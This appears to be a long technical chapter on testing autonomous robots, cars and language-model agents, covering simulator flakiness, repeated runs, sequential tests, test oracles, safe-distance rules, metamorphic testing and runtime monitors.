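Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the cars' positions, perhaps from rounding, grew into these different manoeuvres. This is plausible, but they did not trace the growth step by step.

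In the scenario with five results, the variation had a different cause. A software bug made the car drive straight through a street barrier in every run, and its path looked the same each time. Only the collision count varied, from zero to five. Osikowicz and colleagues attribute this to a known fault in that version of Carla, whose collision sensor can report several collisions in a single frame. Rerunning the test would only have produced more counts from the faulty sensor, and a run with a count of zero could have been recorded as a pass.

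A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts towards the 31.3% as potentially flaky, although it fails every time, so the share whose verdict changed between pass and fail may be smaller. But ten runs will miss some scenarios that vary only rarely. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most. Its standard deviation averaged 0.30 across the 40 scenarios, the same as for a scenario with one collision in one of ten runs and none in the rest. The number of collisions with pedestrians did not vary.

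Osikowicz and colleagues then ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found no variation, even in the vehicles' paths. At first, MetaDrive did not reset properly between scenarios, so they had to reinitialise it before each one. The comparison is imperfect because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving system and included no pedestrians or cyclists, but it shows that a driving simulator can repeat a test exactly.

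### When a search follows a varying score

Variation between runs also misdirects guided searches for dangerous scenarios. Suppose 100 scenarios are equally safe. In each, the robot stays 2 metres clear of its safety limit on average, but the measured margin varies with a standard deviation of half a metre. If each is run once, the lowest of the 100 margins will typically be about 0.75 metres. The search keeps that scenario and builds new ones from it, although it was no more dangerous than the others.

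In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this problem with two simulators and five test set-ups. According to Valle and colleagues, 4% to 68% of the tests were flaky by one definition, depending on the set-up, and up to 74% by another. Rerunning tests could substantially change the scores and the number of failures a search found. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from only a few runs.

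Some researchers discard flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and leaves them out of its data. This makes the data cleaner, but it may remove tests that a safety engineer would want to keep, because a test can be flaky when the car is on the edge between passing and failing.

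Changing the simulator can also change the result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that a car driven by the same lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. The paper therefore proposes a search that runs each scenario in two simulators and favours scenarios that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found did not depend on the choice of simulator, compared with 47% for a search in a single simulator. This filters out many false alarms, but it can also miss a real failure that only one of the simulators models well enough to show.

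### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the robot fails in 5% of runs of one scene. The chance that ten runs are all clean is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten runs will miss the fault more often than not. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 59 runs. For a fault that appears in 1% of runs she needs 299, and for one that appears in 0.1% she needs 2,995. This is the 3/n bound again, solved for the number of runs instead of the failure rate.

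Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if each scenario lasts five minutes. This is a good check of the simulator as a whole, because if every scenario varied in 5% of runs, 300 runs would almost certainly reveal it. But ten runs are too few to check any single scenario well. Running all 128 of their Carla scenarios 59 times each would take one computer about 26 days.

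If the tester wants to estimate how often the robot fails across all its crossings, she should run 1,000 randomly chosen scenes once each rather than 100 scenes ten times each. Ten repeats of a scene share the same street and car, so they add less information than ten new scenes. She needs repeats when a particular scene matters, for example if the robot must never hit a child who steps out from behind a van. She also needs them to find out whether a new release handles that scene better than the old one.

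Teams that test ordinary software sometimes rerun a failed test and accept a pass on a later attempt. With up to three attempts, a test that fails in 5% of runs will end as a pass 99.99% of the time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, generated tests for 36 web services and ran them 100 times on each of two computers. They found flaky tests for 31 of the services. After inspecting nearly 3,000 failing tests, they named differences between computers, messages whose contents change from run to run, and stored data as the most prominent causes. Rerunning a test until it passes makes some sense if the test failed only because a time stamp in a message changed. But if a robot hits a pedestrian in one run out of 20, accepting a later pass discards the most important result, the collision.

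### Stopping when the answer is clear

A tester can often need fewer runs by checking the results as they come in. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two claims after each run and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough.

In 2026, Wald's test gained a new use in testing language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files and calling other software. Suppose an agent used to complete 90% of its tasks, and the team wants to know whether a new version still does or has dropped to 80%. The tester starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, because successes are less likely if the rate has dropped. Each failure doubles the score, because the chance of failure is 20% if the rate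 has dropped and 10% if it hasn't.

If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop, she reports a drop when the score reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, and no drop when it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Five failures or 20 successes in a row are enough to end the test. The sequential test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is either 90% or 80%, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 for the same risks. If the true rate is 85%, the sequential test takes nearly 80 runs on average and sometimes well over 100.

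She has to set these limits beforehand. If she calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as it supports the answer she hoped for, she will be wrong much more than 5% of the time. The example also assumes she knows the old version's rate exactly. If she has to measure that too, a fixed test needs more than 200 runs of each version.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds Wald's test into a tool for language-model agents. The tool reports a pass, a fail or, if there are too few runs to decide, an inconclusive result. Using fewer runs matters because they can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every new version.

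According to the report, sequential testing needed 78% fewer runs across five models and three kinds of task. Wald's test saves about half in the example above, but a larger saving would not be surprising if most of the agents clearly passed or clearly failed. An agent that never fails, for example, needs 20 runs instead of 100. The evidence comes from one independent researcher testing his own tool. His 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, far less than the runs that make the method attractive.

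AgentAssay can also compare how an agent works, such as which tools it uses, and not only whether it succeeds. Bhardwaj reports that this comparison detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. However, an agent can change how it reaches the right answer without getting worse, so someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

Agents vary for more reasons than most software. If the language model picks a different word early on by chance, that can lead to a different search, a different result and a different plan. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve a software issue. If an agent made its usual choice 98% of the time at each of 40 steps, it would follow its usual path from start to finish in about 45% of runs. After a failure, developers may not be able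 to tell whether a defect, chance or an outside service caused it. Huo and colleagues add that current test tools give little help with replaying a run.

The provider may also update the model without telling anyone. In Bhardwaj's opening example, an agent sends 93% of customer requests to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after such an update. Pooling runs from both days would average the results of two different systems.

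Even when the tester can stop early, testing for very rare failures takes many runs. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a robot that never fails from one that fails once in a million crossings, with the same risks of error as before. Wald's test needs about 2.3 million crossings, even if the robot never fails in any of them.

### Finding the cause of a failure that comes and goes

When a test fails, engineers want the shortest input that still causes the failure. One day of simulated traffic in Valle and colleagues' lift tests had more than 6,000 passengers, and only a few of them may have mattered. Delta debugging shortens the input automatically. It cuts the input in half and reruns the test with what is left. If the failure still occurs, it cuts again, and if not, it puts part of the input back.

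Shortening a failing input is unreliable when results vary. If the failure appears in half of all runs and the program tries each shortened input only once, then about half the time it will wrongly put back passengers who had nothing to do with the failure. Valle and colleagues' basic method therefore runs each shortened input 30 times. Because the same input can cause several kinds of failure, the method first groups the original failures by similarity. It then checks whether the shortened input causes the chosen kind about as often as the full input did.

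Thirty runs per candidate take a long time, so a faster version starts with one run. If that run fails in the expected way, the program provisionally accepts the cut and carries on. If it passes, the program makes 30 more runs before deciding, and goes back to an earlier input if necessary. Finally, the program checks that the shortest input still causes the failure reliably. In the lift tests, this version had a lower median time than the basic one in all six cases, although the difference was statistically significant in only two.

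The shorter inputs also reproduced the failures more often than the originals did. For the rover, the faster method's inputs had a median reproduction rate of 100% on two of three circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues think this is because each extra step gives the run another chance to diverge. If each step has a 2% chance of divergence, a run reaches the critical situation 67% of the time after 20 steps and 92% of the time after four.

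This is very useful to the engineer who has to fix the fault, but the 100% does not belong in a risk estimate because it is the chance of failure once the rover is already in the critical situation. The chance of reaching that situation is a separate figure. The method also focuses on the most common kind of failure, on the assumption that it is the most critical. For a robot among people, a rare collision may matter far more than a common failure to finish the route.

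### Fixing the seed

A tester can try to remove all the variation by fixing the seeds, the physics step and the software versions, and by making the simulator and the driving software take turns. To control the order of threads, the tester can use a tool such as rr, which Mozilla's developers built to catch rare test failures. It runs all threads on one processor core, records what happens and replays it exactly. Chance and colleagues suggest building a driving simulator on the same principle.

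Making tests replayable is clearly worthwhile for debugging. An engineer can stop a replayed collision at any moment, inspect the planner's estimates about the other car, and later check that her fix works in the same situation.

A fixed run is much less useful as evidence of safety. If the planner gets stuck with 5% of seeds, a tester who picks one seed at random has a 95% chance of choosing one that passes, and the test will then pass every time she repeats it. Running 59 different seeds would give her a 95% chance of finding the fault, and recording each seed would let her replay it. However, a recorded seed may no longer reproduce the fault after an update. If the new version draws one extra random number at the start, all the later draws shift, and the old seed produces a different run.

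Fixing the order of threads has a similar drawback. If the fixed order always has another thread load the map before the planner reads it, tests will never reveal a fault that appears only when the planner reads first. Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler avoids this by choosing a new order at random for each run. A tester who records the random choices can still repeat an order that failed.

A simulator that takes turns with the driving software can hide slow reactions. The simulated street stands still while the software chooses its next action, so software that needs a fifth of a second to react does as well as software that reacts at once. On a real street, a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 1.7 metres in that time.

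At the junction with four outcomes, a perfectly repeatable simulator would have produced the same outcome in all ten runs. If that had been the safe one, nobody would have learned how close the car was to a collision. For the same reason, MetaDrive's 200 stable scenarios are evidence that the simulator is repeatable, but they don't show that its driver would cope if another car started 10 centimetres further forward.

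Carla's accidental variation is still not a good test of the driver, because it depends partly on how busy the computer is, which has nothing to do with traffic. It is better to make the simulator repeatable and then vary the scene on purpose, recording the seed for every run. For example, testers can shift each car's starting position by amounts that match real measurement errors. The share of failures then depends on an assumption about the road that other people can check.

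Engineers can fix the random seed in a simulator, but they can't make the wind and tyres behave identically in every run on a test track. They can record what a real car's sensors detected and play it back to the same software to find out why the car braked late. But the recorded data doesn't change when the repaired software brakes earlier, so testing the repair takes a new drive or a simulator.

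## How can a test be judged when there is no single correct answer?

A tester who fixes the seed can replay a run, but still has to decide whether the robot behaved well. Suppose the delivery robot finds a fallen branch in the middle of a path 4 metres wide. It can pass on the left, pass on the right, or stop and wait for someone to clear the way. The only requirement is that it must not touch anything or leave the path, so all three are correct.

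Suppose also that the software is completely repeatable and always goes left. If the team stores one run as the expected answer, the test will pass until a new release goes right, and then it will fail although nothing is wrong. Making the software repeatable doesn't prevent this, because the requirement allows more than one correct answer.

Allowing some deviation from the stored answer doesn't help either. The robot is 60 centimetres wide, the branch takes up 1 metre, and the robot has to stay 30 centimetres clear of it. Its centre must therefore be at least 1.1 metres from the middle of the path, and at most 1.7 metres, or a wheel will leave the path. The stored run is 1.4 metres to the left. To accept an equally good run 1.4 metres to the right, the tester would have to allow a deviation of 2.8 metres, which also accepts driving straight into the branch. (So would taking the average of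 the two good runs.)

She needs a test-pass envelope, the set of all outcomes that count as a pass. Here it has three separate parts: a strip on the left, a strip on the right, and stopping short of the branch. Someone also has to limit how long the robot may wait, because otherwise a robot with a dead motor would pass.

### The oracle problem

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, describes programs for which no oracle exists or using one would take too much work. Some of these programs are written because nobody knows the answer they are meant to calculate.

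Having several correct answers, as in the branch example, is a separate difficulty from not knowing what a correct answer is. Autonomous software often has both. If the robot waits 40 seconds at a busy kerb, the wait may have been sensible, or the robot may have missed a safe gap. To find out, the tester has to work out what every car would have done if the robot had gone.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 were about oracles that come from a formal specification, and 245 were about oracles that testers derive from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 were about faults, such as crashes, that are obvious without a specification. The remaining 56 were about reducing the work for people when no automatic oracle is available.

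Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. In general, an oracle can't be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the resulting mistakes misses, when a bad run passes, and false alarms, when a good run fails.

A stricter oracle catches more failures but also gives engineers more false alarms to examine. Suppose 10,000 simulated crossings contain 10 real failures. A strict oracle catches all 10 but also fails 2% of the good runs, leaving engineers about 210 runs to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes 70 hours, not much less than the 83 hours needed to watch all 10,000 half-minute runs. If they loosen the oracle until it fails only 0.1% of good runs, it might catch just six of the real failures. They would then have 16 runs to examine, which would take about five hours,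 but four real failures would be recorded as passes.

### Turning a rule into a number

Testers often state requirements in a temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a car that stops for a school bus but drives on before the bus folds in its sign satisfies "eventually stops" but not "stays stopped until the bus folds in its sign". Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz reviewed 195 studies in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* and found that temporal logic was the most common way to write requirements.

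Some versions, such as signal temporal logic, also give each run a score that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score for "at least 1 metre from the nearest moving car" is the distance minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest score during the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

Suppose the robot must always stay at least 1 metre from moving cars and must, within a minute, get at least 6 metres from the kerb where it started. Four runs might score like this:

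| Run | Closest car | Furthest from starting kerb | "Always" score | "Eventually" score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 2.5 m | 8 m | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Waits for the car, then goes | 1.8 m | 8 m | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sets off too late | 0.7 m | 8 m | −0.3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Never leaves the kerb | 1.8 m | 0 m | 0.8 | −6 | −6 |

The formula accepts both good behaviours without anyone having to list them. The size of the score is less reliable than its sign. Going at once scores higher than waiting, but only because the car happened to pass further away. The robot that never leaves the kerb scores far lower than the one that came within 70 centimetres of a moving car, because the formula counts a metre of missing progress the same as a metre of missing clearance. The tester can rescale the two parts, but then she has to decide how much progress a metre of clearance is worth.

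A formula can also hold simply because the condition it tests never arose. "If a pedestrian steps out, the robot stops within two seconds" is true of every run in which no pedestrian steps out. If a pedestrian steps out in 30 of 1,000 runs and the robot stops in time in 15 of them, 98.5% of runs satisfy the formula, even though the robot failed in half the runs with a pedestrian. The tester therefore has to count how often the condition arose as well as how often the formula held.

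Temporal logic's popularity in research is weak evidence that it works well in practice. Araujo and colleagues found that many of the studies did not rigorously measure how effective their methods were, and found very little evidence of use in industry.

### Any output the model allows

A team that has a model of the robot's decisions can use it as the oracle. The model lists the outputs allowed after each sequence of events. Under a rule called ioco, for "input-output conformance", the software conforms if every output it can produce next is on the model's list. In symbols, out(software after σ) ⊆ out(model after σ) for every sequence σ that the model describes. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed the rule in the 1990s.

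If the model allows steering left, steering right or doing nothing after "branch ahead", software that always steers left conforms. A stricter rule, requiring the software and the model to be able to do exactly the same things, would fail this software because it never steers right.

Ioco counts doing nothing as an output, so if the model lists only "pull over" after "fire engine behind", a robot that carries on without reacting fails. But a robot that always waits conforms wherever the model lists waiting as an option. Ioco also doesn't limit what the software does after an input that the model leaves out, so if the modellers forgot about trams, any response to a tram conforms.

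Models of machines often get the timing slightly wrong, so the oracle reports failures when the model and the machine differ only in when something happened. Barr and colleagues describe a tool that goes back in the model and adjusts a timer or an input to bring the model closer to the machine. This removes false alarms but can also hide a real fault. If the tool may move an event by half a second, the oracle can no longer detect that a robot brakes half a second late.

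### A safe distance, worked through

Some driving requirements are simple enough to express as exact limits on what a car may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. They can't guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it.

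One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. A car following another must leave enough room for the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating until it does. The smallest safe gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, t is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

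Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car's greatest acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at b = 4 metres per second squared and the front car at B = 8. During the response time, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres a second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

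The table shows how this changes with the assumed braking, and whether a car following at 35 metres is far enough back.

| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Smallest safe gap | Is 35 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 m | No |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 m | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 m | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 m | No |
| 4 | No limit | 65.4 m | No |

The same recording can therefore get either answer, depending on two numbers that don't appear in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car has no way to determine how well the front car brakes. If its software uses too low a value for the front car's braking, the guarantee may fail. If the software allows for an instant stop, it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers.

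A simpler envelope can look as good as RSS if the tester tries only one speed. At 20 metres a second, the two-second rule requires 40 metres, almost the same as RSS. At 10 metres a second it requires 20 metres while RSS requires 14.1, and at 30 it requires 60 while RSS requires 79.1. A car 70 metres behind another at 30 metres a second passes the two-second rule but fails RSS.

Too small a gap is not always the car's fault, because another driver may have just cut in. An oracle that checked only distances would fail a careful car in that case, so RSS judges the car by its response. For half a second, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

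The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead assumes that the gap is safe at first. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the required response. That response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and then the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal model of this rule and a proof of it with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the reasoning. The paper's monitors, derived from the same model, then check whether the behavior of simulated cars matches it.

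### When the envelope is wrong

A mathematical envelope can also contain mistakes. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that someone at a car-parts company had found in the original derivation and posted on LinkedIn.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the original formula, which compares where the two cars finally stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are slowing down, even though by the formula it should stop behind the front car. The published proof avoids this by assuming that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's best, but a tester who copies only the formula may miss this assumption.

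For example, suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can brake at only 4, both travelling at 20 metres a second. The original formula gives a negative minimum gap, so any gap would be safe, even with the bumpers almost touching. But in the half second before the car starts braking, it gains 0.75 metres on the lorry and ends up 3 metres a second faster. It gains another 1.1 metres before its brakes bring it down to the lorry's speed. The corrected formula requires a gap of about 1.9 metres.

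The safe gap also depends on the road. A 10% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 metre per second squared, which raises the safe gap in the main example from 40 metres to about 55. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the front car is on dry road, the gap must be about 206 metres. Koopman and colleagues point out that few people would want a car that always kept the distance needed for an icy hill.

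They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own braking values. The proof can then be exact for each set, and the uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which set it is in. Testers have to check this recognition as well as the distance the car keeps, because a car may keep the right distance for a dry road while driving on a wet one.

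### What a careful driver would have done

RSS is based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on the society. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive but not aggressive driving, and calls the line between the two social.

Another way to set the pass mark is to simulate a careful human driver in the same scene and require the software to do at least as well. Suppose a crate falls from a lorry in front of a car going at 20 metres a second. The simulated driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and needs 52.6 metres to stop. If the crate lands 60 metres ahead, software that hits it fails. If it lands 40 metres ahead, the simulated driver would hit it too, so the software does not fail for hitting it.

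This envelope can be too loose. With the same brakes, software that reacts in half a second would stop in 38.6 metres, short of the crate. Yet a car with that software would pass even if it hit the crate, because a person could not have avoided the collision. Even a car that never brakes would pass. The tester can correct this last fault by comparing speeds at impact, which would be about 13 metres a second for the reference driver and 20 for the car that never braked. The simulation cannot settle whether software should have to use its faster reactions.

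### When rules conflict

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, so the oracle must rank the rules by importance. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in a vehicle's path. The vehicle must swerve into the next lane to avoid a crash, even if that breaks a rule about lane lines, provided swerving would not cause another collision.

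The simplest way to rank rules is to compare two actions on the most important rule first and look at the next rule only if they tie. This works well for the swerve, but less well when a car is stuck behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line. If staying in the lane ranks above making progress, the best action is to wait behind the van for as long as it is there. If the order is reversed, the car should cross the line even to save half a second. Most people would want the car to wait a little and then go round when the road is clear. No strict ranking of those two rules produces that behaviour, so someone has to add a limit on the waiting time.

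The condition in Mobileye's example is also hard to check. To decide whether a car that crashed could have avoided it without causing another collision, the oracle has to examine manoeuvres that the car didn't make. With five levels of steering and five of braking, and a new choice every half second for five seconds, there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. If an oracle tries a few simple swerves and one works, the crash was avoidable, but if none works, that is only weak evidence that it was unavoidable. Judging a single test can therefore involve the same growth in possibilities that makes it impossible to test every case.

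### A second program as the judge

Testers can also compare the software with another program that does the same job, which Weyuker and a colleague, Davis, called a pseudo-oracle. A different team should write the second program, possibly in a different programming language, so that it is less likely to contain the same mistakes. But Knight and Leveson found with their 27 versions that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same inputs, and the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both programs make.

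A second program causes the opposite problem in the branch example. If two good planners each go left half the time, they will disagree in half of all runs without either being wrong. A second program is more useful for parts of the job that have one correct answer, such as how far away the car is.

Teams that test language-model agents increasingly use another language model as the judge. A customer's question, for example, can have many good polite replies, and the judge can assess whether each one is acceptable. Because it can give different verdicts on the same reply, it fits what Barr and colleagues call a probabilistic oracle. By their definition, the oracle only has to be right noticeably more often than chance, because the tester can then repeat the query until the verdict is as certain as they like.

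If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts on the same reply is right 94% of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 99.6% of the time. But the judge might instead get the same 80% of replies right every time and the rest wrong every time, perhaps because it passes any reply that claims a refund was sent. Fifteen verdicts are then no better than one. A person can discover this by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts, and a script can check the payment records, without using the judge, to see whether the refund was sent.

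### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether the results of two runs are related as they should be, which may be possible even when nobody knows the right result for either run. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) uses the example of an online shop. A tester can't easily check that a search has found every matching product. But if she repeats the search for one region only, the results must be a subset of the first ones, and if they aren't, something is wrong.

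Li and colleagues tested autopilots this way. In one test, they added a vehicle that should not have changed how LMDrive drove. They didn't need to know the ideal way to drive, only that the car should have driven the same way with and without the added vehicle.

The relation has to hold for every correct system, which is harder to ensure than it seems. Adding light rain to a picture should hardly change the steering, but heavy rain should make a good driver slow down, so a test that requires the same speed with and without heavy rain will fail a car that correctly slows down. If the tester mirrors the scene with the branch, a robot that prefers the left will still go left, which is acceptable even though its path is not the mirror image of the first one.

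Adigun and colleagues tried metamorphic testing on simulated drones that flew between two points 100 metres apart and back. One relation applied to two drones flying side by side with no obstacles. Each drone's outbound and return flights had to match to within 1 metre in distance and 3 seconds in time, without any avoidance manoeuvres. The relation held in every run but one, in which a drone took a few seconds to detect that it had arrived, making the times differ by about 7 seconds.

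They attributed this to an overloaded computer and raised the limit from 3 seconds to 10, after which they had no more failures. That was a reasonable response to a false alarm, but a drone that hovers over its target for 9 seconds on one of the flights would now pass, even though the whole flight takes less than two minutes at 1 metre a second. If the real drone's computer can also be overloaded, the alarm may not have been false.

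Another relation applied to flights out and back with obstacles in the way. The original plan was to require the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions. But a drone may correctly choose different paths there and back, so the final relation required only at least one manoeuvre each way, which is very loose. In one run that passed, the drone made 12 manoeuvres and flew 189.5 metres on the way out, where the shortest path was about 100 metres, then flew 126.7 metres back.

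The drone zigzagged because it backed away from an obstacle until it no longer had to avoid it, then flew towards it again. It also touched a fire engine twice while flying level with the ladder on the roof, because its laser scanner measured only in one plane. The relation counts manoeuvres, so neither the zigzag nor the contact with the fire engine would violate it. Adigun and colleagues found these problems by looking at the logs and watching the drones.

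When two drones flew to the same target, they sometimes kept dodging each other in the same direction and drifted further away. One such run took more than 13 minutes, while most took between one and three. The two drones still had very similar times within each run, so a relation that only compared one drone with the other would have accepted the slow run, because a comparison cannot detect a fault that affects both sides equally.

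Adigun and colleagues' results support the claim that metamorphic testing helps engineers learn how an autonomous system behaves, but not their stronger conclusion that it is well suited to such systems. They didn't plant known faults or count how many the metamorphic relations detected, so their study can't show how many faults remain undetected when a system satisfies those relations.

### Passing for the wrong reason

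A car can also stay inside a good envelope without having the ability being tested. It may do so by luck, but *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* also warns of over-fitting, in which a system learns to pass a fixed set of tests. The paper suggests varying the tests at random, but the tester has to vary the features that the system has over-fitted to. If the software recognises only the three pedestrian models in the simulator, for example, new road layouts won't reveal the problem.

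Pairs of runs are useful here as well. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the right side of a path, and the robot passes her on the left in all 20 runs. The tester removes the pedestrian and runs the scene 20 more times. If the robot still always goes left, the first 20 passes are no evidence that it detected her. The tester can then put the pedestrian on the left. If the robot now goes right, it is probably responding to her, but if it still goes left and hits her, it was just going left by default.

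The tester has to move only the simulated pedestrian. If a lamp post moves too, the robot may be avoiding the lamp post instead of the pedestrian.

The tester could also look inside the software and require its detector to have reported the pedestrian at least two seconds before the robot reached her. This would catch a robot that avoided her only because its planner happened to pick a safe path. But it would also fail a robot whose camera missed her but whose laser scanner stopped it in time. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether the robot will ever have to rely on the camera alone. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of detected pedestrians to inspect, in which case the tester can only move the pedestrian again and see what the robot does.

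## What do engineers and regulators rely on when testing is not enough?

Every kind of testing leaves some cases out, but someone still has to decide whether to allow the robot on the street. Engineers can keep it out of some situations, let a simpler program overrule it in the most dangerous ones, or release only a few robots at first. They then have to convince a regulator, or at least their own managers, that the testing and these precautions together make the robot safe enough.

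### Leaving situations out

The easiest response is to narrow the operational design domain. Suppose the team sends the robot out only on dry days, in daylight, and on streets where cars do at most 30 kilometres an hour. Three of the team's ten variables then have fewer than ten values: rain has one, light has perhaps four, and car speed has six. The ten billion combinations become 240 million, and the time to simulate them all falls from 9,500 years to about 230. That is still too long, even before counting what the driver might do in each scene.

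The restriction is useful only if the robot can tell when conditions no longer meet it. Suppose rain begins during one trip in 50, and the rain sensor misses it 5% of the time. One trip in 1,000 then continues in rain, which the team has deliberately not tested. If the robot fails on one in 100 of those trips, rain alone causes an average of one failure per 100,000 trips. Some conditions are harder to detect than rain, such as black ice, which the robot may not detect until it slides.

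It also needs somewhere safe to go. If rain starts when the robot is 3 metres into the road, it can't stop there, so the team still has to test it in rain, at least for finishing a crossing. Cars have the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a paper that the United Kingdom submitted to a UN working group in September 2026. The paper lists open questions about the condition a car should reach after leaving its domain or developing a fault, including how to define that condition, how to assess its risk, and whether automated driving should then be switched off.

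Restrictions on where a car may drive are the easiest to enforce. Waymo could take its cars off freeways in May 2026 while it worked on how they handle construction sites, because a car's map shows whether it is on a freeway. But construction sites and fire engines also appear on ordinary streets, so restricting cars to certain roads cannot keep them away from all of them. Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* reports that American regulators are writing new rules after incidents involving robotaxis in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency responders.

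### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

A runtime monitor watches the main software in operation and intervenes when a safety condition is about to be broken. Koopman and Wagner recommended a monitor and actuator pair, in which the actuator is the complex part that decides what to do and sends the commands. The monitor checks only whether the result is safe, and shuts the function down if it isn't. Engineers then need their strongest evidence for the monitor alone. A fault in the actuator may stop the robot from working, but shouldn't hurt anyone as long as the monitor works.

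A monitor for the delivery robot could start with a single rule that stops the robot before the kerb if a car could arrive before it finishes crossing. At 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs half a metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the robot can roll 20 centimetres further. The monitor must therefore decide whether to stop the robot while it is still 70 centimetres from the kerb. From there the robot needs 6.7 seconds to reach the far side, so the monitor stops it if any car could arrive sooner.

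This rule needs only the robot's position and speed and the arrival time of the nearest car, not route planning or the ability to recognise a dog. The program that checks it is small enough for a model checker to search every state, whatever the planner does. The safe-distance rule for cars can serve as a monitor in the same way. For a language-model agent, a monitor might be a few lines of code that block any payment above £100, although no rule that short can decide whether an email is misleading.

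One objection is that the monitor may rely on the same sensor data as the main software. Suppose the main software would drive into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent an accident in one of every 1,000 such cases. If those failures are independent, the robot has an accident about once in a million hours. But if a fifth of the dangerous cases arise because the radar missed a car, and the monitor uses the same radar, it will miss those cars too. The robot then has an accident about once in 5,000 hours, 200 times as often, even though the proof of the monitor's rule is correct.

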